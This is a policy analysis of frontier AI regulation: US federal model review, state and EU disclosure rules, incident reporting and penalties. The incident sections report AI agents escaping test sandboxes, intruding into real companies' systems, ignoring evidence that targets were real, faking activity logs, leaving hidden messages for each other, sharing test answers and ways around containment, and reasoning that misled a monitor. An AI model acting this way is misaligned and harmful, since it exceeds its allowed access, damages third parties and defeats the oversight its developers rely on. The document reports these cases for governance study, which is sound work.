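Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the review is a de facto licensing system in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration, like a licensing authority, now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost two products. In Conner's view, the export controls are an implicit threat that makes later cooperation voluntary in name only. In *The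 Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, Conner adds that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers.

Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, treats June's events as confirmation that the order was "de facto involuntary licensing", the phrase its author had used when Trump signed it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 request settled whether Anthropic was a special case.

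The administration maintains that the review is voluntary, as stated in the order, and no developer has to submit a model. According to Lutnick, the export controls addressed a specific risk and ended once that risk had changed. The review has not kept all dangerous capabilities off the market. By early September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cyber risk threshold.

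A developer can legally decline the review, because a president can instruct agencies by executive order but can't alone create a new permit requirement for private companies. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute.

Export-control law, however, does come from Congress and can compel companies to comply. In principle its reach is limited, because it restricts foreigners' access, not publication to Americans. The June directive ended access for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. It also isn't obvious that a power aimed at weapons of mass destruction covers finding software flaws. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did little to settle how far that power extends.

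The main alternative explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. If the June directive was partly a punishment, it is weaker evidence of how the government will treat other companies. But the GPT-5.6 request went to a competitor, and the partner messages continued into September. "Licensing" fairly describes how releases have worked for the few American companies with leading closed models, although the law does not require them to have a licence.

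The review also works poorly for companies as a form of licensing. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a decision the applicant can challenge and some security afterwards. Fable lost its market three days after launch, even though it had undergone government testing. Anthropic, Transformer and Conner all accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and they want Congress to create that power with clear standards. Conner also proposes review by courts.

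### What a developer can plan on

Developer A, the large American company with a closed model, should assume that the government will want to see the model. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release schedules. The rest of the process is harder to predict.

| Question | What A can plan on | What A can't know in advance |
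|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Probably, if it is among the strongest closed models at hacking | The benchmark, the threshold and whether other risks count |
| How long does the review take? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | How long officials will want the partner stage to last |
| Who gets early access? | A submits customers' names and officials clear them | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
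| What result will A get? | The order requires no formal approval | Which findings would lead officials to ask for limits |
| Is the model safe from intervention after release? | No, even if officials tested it beforehand | Whether the government would use export controls again |

The uncertainty about foreign governments affects testing as well as sales. If A wants UK AISI to examine the model before launch, it should ask the federal reviewers early whether the framework allows that.

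A's launch calendar in the previous section put federal access in the last month and had no partner stage. Suppose A hands over the model when its full evaluations end, 28 days before the planned launch. If the agencies take 30 days and the partners then have the model for 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, the public launch comes 15 days late. If A waits until its safeguards are finished, so that officials see a nearly final version, the launch comes 43 days late. The state transparency reports would probably be due when the partner stage starts rather than at the public launch, as would the EU's Model Report if any partner has commercial access in the EU.

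The Fable case suggests some cheap precautions. A should keep its previous model running for customers who lose access to the new one, and it should be able to confirm the nationality of at least its larger business users. Records comparing its safeguards and hacking results with those of competing models would help it answer a report like Amazon's within days. A smaller company that officials haven't briefed would face the harder choice of whether to join a process whose terms it hasn't read.

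Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights, has nothing to submit under the framework as described. Its risk in the United States comes from the Commerce Department, which has considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. Listing would cut off US access without a licence.

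## What must be published and what goes to regulators in confidence

The US state laws require developers to publish most of what they report about their testing, and state officials mostly read the same redacted versions as the public. In the EU and China, officials get a detailed file in confidence, while the public gets a summary or an entry on a list. What the public learns from UK AISI and CAISI depends on their agreements with developers. The US federal review and its rules are both confidential.

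| Document | What the public can read | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| State safety framework | The framework, with redactions | The same version |
| State transparency report | The report, with redactions | The same version |
| State summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | The summaries, in confidence |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | A summary of findings and a redacted copy | The redacted copy |
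| EU safety framework and Model Report | Summaries, if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full text, in confidence |
| Chinese filing | The service's entry on the official list | The security assessment and its attachments |
| UK AISI and CAISI test results | Whatever the testers publish | The testers' own results |

### What a California transparency report contains

Most of the basic report is product information. Under the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A small developer could publish all of this without mentioning safety tests.

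A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework for that model.

The developer can include all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies publish with a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing pre-release test results in these cards as common practice, so the duty changes little for companies that already do it. The act sets no minimum length for the summaries and doesn't expressly require numbers.

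New York's list is the same. McDermott notes that Illinois also wants the summaries in machine-readable form, which should make developers easier to compare.

Summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models are confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to officials who specifically need the information. The New York State Senate text also exempts them, but lets the state office share them with other government bodies. In Illinois, they go to the emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The public may therefore learn nothing about the risks of a developer's strongest model while only the developer's staff can use it.

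### What a Model Report contains

The EU's Model Report is much more detailed. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory must give the AI Office:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and the versions on offer, along with the rules it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
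- all test results relevant to a systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any human baselines;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability;
- the safeguards and their known limits, and the measures that protect the weights from theft;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
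- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the wider risk, such as a far more efficient way to train models.

The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops the developer from sending only flattering examples, but if one answer in ten shows a problem, five samples will miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more, and 50 samples would miss it only about 0.5 percent of the time.

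Some of this information would be valuable to competitors, which is one reason the report is confidential. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect what they receive under it, including trade secrets. A developer that hasn't signed the Code gets the same protection, but has no fixed list of what to include.

In the EU, a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. California has no such exception, so a cheaper version of a flagship model may need a public report there but not in the EU.

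### One pathogen result in both documents

The invented biology trial from earlier sections illustrates how much the public and regulators each learn. With only web search, 10 of 100 novices completed a harmless stand-in for one weapon-making step, and 45 of 100 did so with Developer A's unprotected model. After allowing for its safety margin, Developer A treats the model as having reached its high biological tier.

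Suppose A then adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests and repeats the trial with another 100 novices. This time 14 finish. A concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

In the Model Report, A has to give all three success rates and explain how it ran the trial. From these, an official can calculate that the protected model's apparent benefit of four percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −5 to 13, so the filter may have removed the model's help completely, or novices using the model may still succeed more than twice as often as those with web search alone. The official can ask for a larger trial.

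In California, A could write that the unprotected model substantially helped novices with one biology task, that the protected model gave no statistically significant help, and that an outside evaluator reviewed the work. This would probably comply, because the act requires only a summary. But "no statistically significant help" sounds more reassuring than the data are, and readers can't check it without the numbers.

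| | AI Office, from the Model Report | Public and state officials, from a brief California report |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 10, 45 and 14 out of 100 | Substantial help without safeguards, no significant help with them |
| Method | Task, scoring, tools and time allowed | A trial with novices |
| Sample sessions | At least five, chosen at random | None |
| Filter | How it works and its known limits | A added safeguards |
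| Decision to release | A's reasons and what would undermine them | A followed its framework |
| Outside evaluators | Their report, if available | How far they were involved |

The public summary under the EU Code would resemble the last column, since it needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

A's California report must cover every catastrophic-risk assessment that A carries out under its framework, including those with reassuring conclusions. A therefore can't leave out the trial on the grounds that help with one step falls short of a catastrophic risk.

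### Who decides what to redact

In California, the developer decides what to redact from the documents it publishes. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York has copied this rule.

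In its account of the trial, A could reasonably redact the laboratory instructions and the requests that got past its filter. It would be harder to justify redacting the success rates, which give an attacker no practical help and reveal little about how A built the model. But no California official routinely sees the unredacted text, so an unjustified redaction could go unnoticed unless someone investigated.

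EU signatories can redact the version they send to the AI Office only where national security laws that apply to them require it. If US officials classified their findings about A's hacking results, A might have to leave those findings out. Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights, might face the same problem under Chinese secrecy law.

From 2028, Illinois auditors will be able to compare redacted documents with the originals. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. According to McDermott, the developer must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years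 afterwards.

The law only partly gives the public the "verifiable disclosure" that, according to a policy adviser quoted by Illinois Senate Democrats, replaces blind trust, because the audited company redacts the report about itself. An auditor who found that A had skipped a promised test would have to report it as a material deviation, but A might try to redact the details on security grounds. The published summary should make it harder for A to conceal the finding altogether.

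### The duty not to mislead

All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's wording appears to cover a blog post or an interview with the chief executive, because it isn't limited to official documents. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

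If A wrote that its model "cannot help novices with biological weapons tasks", the statement would be false, because A's own trial found otherwise. If A reported only the protected model's result, the summary might be accurate, but readers could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. That matters because the filter's protection would disappear if someone stole the weights. A could defend leaving out the exact rates much more easily than leaving out the unprotected result.

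Outsiders rarely have the data to prove that a statement is false, so employees are an important check. Kodama and Chen explain that California protects employees from retaliation if they tell a government agency about misleading statements on catastrophic risk, provided they have reasonable cause to believe the statements are unlawful. The protection covers all staff in California, including those who don't work on safety.

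The EU has a narrower rule on accuracy. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, but the rule doesn't cover public statements.

### Chinese filings and government test results

The public sees only the service's name and filing number from a Chinese filing. A user can therefore confirm that officials accepted the chatbot but can't find out whether it scored 91 or 99 percent, or how many rounds of testing it needed.

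State-backed testing in China adds little information about individual models. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. Regulators and developers can learn about common weaknesses from such reports, but a company can't use anonymised results to choose between two models.

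The British and American testers publish selectively too. UK AISI named Mythos when it reported on the simulated network attack, but much of its Frontier AI Trends Report describes the best models as a group. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese open models, which it can test without an agreement. A developer that invites either body to test an unreleased model should agree in writing on what the testers may publish, whether they may name the model, and how long the company has to fix a flaw before they disclose it.

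Private evaluators have firmer rights under the EU Code. When they test a model after its release, a signatory's disclosure rules may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk. If a university team defeated A's biology filter, A could probably delay publication of the working method for longer, but would find it harder to justify suppressing the fact that the filter had failed.

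### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

The best count comes from SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives these results:

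| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. For 22 of the 31 models with results, the results came after launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day. The delay is a particular problem for open models, because users may already have copied the weights.

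The companies may have tested many of the other models without publishing the results. Services that went through filing must at least have had a security assessment, but the assessment covers forbidden content, not whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The 3.6 percent figure also seems to weight minor variants and flagship models equally. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and few of those can have been frontier models. The period begins in 2021, when publishing such results was less common than now. Counting only the strongest models since 2025 might give a higher figure.

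A low publication rate doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because Chinese filing doesn't require them to publish test results. B could file its chatbot in China and send a complete Model Report to the AI Office without publishing any safety results, if it concluded that a public summary wasn't necessary under the Code.

The reported figures include no Western companies, so they can't show how far Chinese developers are behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls publication common practice but doesn't say what share of releases it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* rates companies instead of counting releases. It found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but urged Meta to make the framework's thresholds measurable. A Western company can therefore publish a long document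 that doesn't let readers judge whether a test result is acceptable.

A fair comparison would check whether every Chinese and Western model above 10^25 FLOP released since August 2025 had a public dangerous-capability result by launch. The gap between Chinese and Western disclosure may widen in any case, because the US state laws require large frontier developers to publish summaries for each new frontier model, while a Chinese lab that stays below 10^26 FLOP does not have to.

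### Public scrutiny and dangerous detail

Publishing results lets people outside the company and the regulator find mistakes. If A published its three success rates and the number of participants, any statistician could see that the second trial was too small to show that the filter worked. The AI Office can do the same calculation, but its technical unit is small and may have dozens of reports to read. Customers need the information too. Developer C, the European firm that fine-tunes B's model, has no right to see B's Model Report, so it may have to repeat tests B has already run.

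Some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of A's trial could show which laboratory step the model makes easier, and examples of successful attacks on the filter would help people repeat them. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them. However, these risks come from a small part of the material. The public could judge much of A's reasoning from the success rates, sample sizes, risk tiers and the role of outside evaluators, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

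Deciding what to publish about internal models is harder, because even high-level information about them can affect competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers can handle most of the difficulties with general public statements, redacted reports or secure audits of the kind other industries use. It acknowledges that more openness about AI-assisted research could intensify the race between companies, but considers the risk minimal because regulators and outside experts could supervise developers better. Better supervision might make the race safer, but a company would still have a reason to hurry if it learned that a rival's internal model was speeding up research. This supports keeping some details of internal use confidential, provided that a competent official receives them.

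The EU provides for an official to see material withheld from the public, but it guarantees the public little. US states require developers to publish a summary, but they don't routinely collect what developers remove from it. If company A released its model only in the United States and declined voluntary government testing, it wouldn't have to show anyone outside the company the redacted parts of its published documents until the first Illinois audits in 2028, unless an investigator demanded them.

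## Reporting serious incidents, including those that happen during testing

Developers have to report a serious incident within days or hours of learning about it, whereas they can plan when they publish test results. The three American states mostly require a report only when someone is hurt or a disaster happens. The EU's rules also cover serious damage to property and, for signatories of the Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breaches. In 2026, models from several leading developers, including Anthropic, entered real companies' systems during tests. The state laws probably didn't require Anthropic to report its incidents, but the EU rules may have.

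### Definitions in the three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly text list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
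- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable even if it causes no harm. A model that stole $10 million on its own initiative would probably not trigger a report, because the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

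The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model. The states' reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

### Recipients and deadlines

| Rule and type of incident | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
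| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
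| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, developers that haven't signed the Code | Same | "Without undue delay" |

The enacted text of the Illinois act sets a 72-hour deadline, although summaries of the act disagree about it. New York gives two starting points for its 72 hours, and a careful developer will use the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that on November 10 the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened a portal for large developers to register.

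The first state report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, so the public will have to rely on yearly summaries without company names, which start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The EU's definition and the Code's extra category

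Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

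The Code sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company, although the definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks as such. A signatory also has to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to one of the listed harms.

The Act sets separate deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, which are easy to confuse with the Code's. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains those rules but does not cover reports under Article 55, as Freshfields also points out. The Commission published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according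 to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Code requires more than the state laws do. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

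### China, the US federal government and the UK

China's main incident rules are the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since November 1, 2025. Most network operators have to report a sufficiently serious incident to the CAC's provincial office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The incident must harm a network, an information system or its data. It is serious enough if, for example, it leaks more than a million people's personal data or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan.

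These rules don't treat a model's behaviour as an incident in itself. If a model broke into a company's network and did enough damage, the intrusion would count as a cyberattack, but the duty to report it seems to fall on that company. They would not cover a model that deceived its developer without damaging any system. The Interim Measures address a different problem by requiring chatbot providers to report illegal content they discover.

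No single US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but a White House demand doesn't create a legal duty by itself. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice government form had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). After the demand, the task force assigned an official to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026).

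The UK has no incident-reporting law for frontier developers.

### What happened in the tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied it.

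The three models behaved differently:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but carried on. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Mythos 5** put harmful software online, which ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. It repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

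In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It also revised its July assessment that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. Meta and Google have confirmed similar events in their own tests.

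Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that UK AISI reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Whether the state laws required a report

Assuming that Anthropic's models used more than 10^26 FLOP and that all three state laws were in force, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control would not apply, because none of the accounts mentions the theft of a model's weights or an injury. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophic risk.

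The remaining ground for reporting is deception, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. However, tests of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation didn't always match its internal state. The model's reasoning also misled a new monitoring system that Anthropic later ran on the transcript. But a mistaken or self-serving argument is not necessarily a deceptive technique aimed at the developer, and the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

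OpenAI's Hugging Face case is harder to dismiss. A METR report cited by Mission Local found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception meant to defeat monitoring. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

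California officials nevertheless said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The best argument for their position is that the agents' deception didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. That is debatable, because the models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company on their own, and the act gives no method for measuring an increase in risk.

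### Whether the EU rules required a report

Anthropic's incidents fit the Code better. Three intrusions into production systems could well count as serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. The Opus 4.7 case might also involve fundamental rights, because the model downloaded user data in bulk, but this depends on whose data it took.

The main obstacle is that the Act excludes testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A test that accidentally reached the internet took place partly in the real world, but the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to cover only deliberate trials.

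In the Commission's view, the duties start with the main training run, so a breach by an early version of a model that Anthropic later sold in the EU would be reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach chiefly on a research model it had never released. Under the Commission's reading, that model would be outside the rules unless it shared a training run with a released model. OpenAI still notified EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI.

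The table counts from July 24, by which time Anthropic had identified the first three incidents. An official might count from July 23, when Anthropic first found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

| Rule | Was a report required? | Deadline if it was |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | August 8 |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | July 27 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Probably for models later sold in the EU, doubtful for the research model | July 29 |
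| China, if the same had happened there | Probably not, because the known damage was too small | Within four hours |
| US federal law | No general duty | None |

Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27, and published its account three days later. None of this would have replaced a report to a regulator. A report within 72 hours would have contained the diagnosis that Anthropic later revised. The states would have allowed Anthropic to correct the report, while the Code would have required updates until the incident was resolved.

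### The German wiki

Another OpenAI case tests the EU rules. In the spring of 2026, thousands of its agents took over a German-language wiki for programmers. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and ways around the limits meant to contain them, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers made this public on September 4.

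The agents apparently stole nothing, and anyone was allowed to edit the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the case fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* notes that the Commission confirmed this on September 7 but wouldn't say when the report arrived. Even if the duty to report applied, outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

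### Undetected incidents and a broader definition

Most of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company's first search missed it. A developer that rarely reads its test logs will have fewer incidents to report than one that looks carefully. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois stops a developer from delaying its conclusion once it knows the facts, but doesn't require it to look for them. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so including a specific promise to review test logs in the framework would help.

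The states could require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it causes no injury. Anthropic's experience suggests that this would not send officials too many trivial reports. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, but the search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The rule would still miss the German wiki case, so legislators would also need to cover models that evade containment without breaking into anything.

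Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for strengthening SB 53. GovAI argues that reporting alone isn't enough, because the EU doesn't require an independent investigation afterwards. Although no law required it, Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

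## Enforcement powers and penalties

The European Commission has the strongest powers over a developer that tests badly or hides its results. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand information, require safeguards, have a model taken off the EU market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In the three American states, attorneys general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Chinese authorities can suspend a chatbot, while the UK has no power specific to frontier testing. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent formal questions to many developers but had announced no fine.

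### What the Commission can order

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. If these fail, it has three formal powers, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity:

1. **Information.** The AI Office can demand documents such as a Model Report and the test results behind it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a developer doesn't answer, the office can send another request, after which the developer risks a fine.
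2. **Access.** The office can demand access to the model to test it.
3. **Measures.** The Commission can require a developer to meet its obligations, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer can sometimes settle with the Commission by offering commitments that deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Developer A, the large American company, might promise a bigger biology trial and a stronger filter to avoid a long dispute.

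The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 allow it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. It would therefore be harder to use these measures against a model that turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule.

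The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing information or access, giving misleading answers and ignoring a required measure are each punishable on their own, so a developer could be fined for a false answer about a harmless model. The Act sets the same 3 percent limit for every ground, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

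Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so developers should keep their test records at least that long. A developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, but the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

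The outcome is less clear if a rich developer refuses to withdraw a model. The Commission can fine the developer for refusing. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but doesn't set a rate.

### How the AI Office treats signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code of Practice mainly affects how much a developer has to explain, and it doesn't change the maximum fine. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories, while other developers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

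Suppose two companies run the same biology trial, but only one has signed the Code. Officials already know the format of the signatory's Model Report, but they could question the other company several times about its own process.

The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This should help a signatory that followed most of the Code and made an honest mistake. But the Act doesn't say that commitments can only lower a fine, so they might not help a signatory that promised outside evaluation and secretly skipped it.

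There is little public evidence so far that the Commission treats signatories differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed and still received formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in August that the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. A developer's willingness to answer informal questions may therefore matter as much as whether it has signed.

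### State penalties

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the penalties in California, New York and Illinois. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and private citizens can't sue under it.

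Only California can impose these penalties in December 2026, and Illinois can't punish a developer for breaking its safety framework until 2028.

The total depends on how a court counts violations. If A skipped a test it had promised in its framework, published a misleading summary and then failed to report an incident, California could reasonably seek $3 million. Ten violations in each state would cost A at most $66 million: $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two states. This assumes the higher limit applies from the second violation, even if the state brings all ten in one case.

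### Chinese and British powers

China's Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Officials apply penalties from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If none of these laws provides a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

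Under China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, a company that fails to stop prohibited content can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, but only for misusing personal data. For a company of A's size, losing the service would usually cost more than a fine for prohibited content.

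In the UK, a developer could refuse to give AISI a model without facing a penalty. British regulators can impose large fines under data protection and online safety law, but not for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Declining the US federal review carries no penalty either, although the government has used export controls as leverage.

### Maximum fines for Developers A and B

A has $20 billion in yearly revenue. Developer B, the Chinese lab that publishes its weights, has $300 million.

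| Regime | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | €15 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | Not covered |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, in each state | Not covered |
| China | Depends on the other law broken | Depends on the other law broken |
| UK, for frontier testing | None | None |

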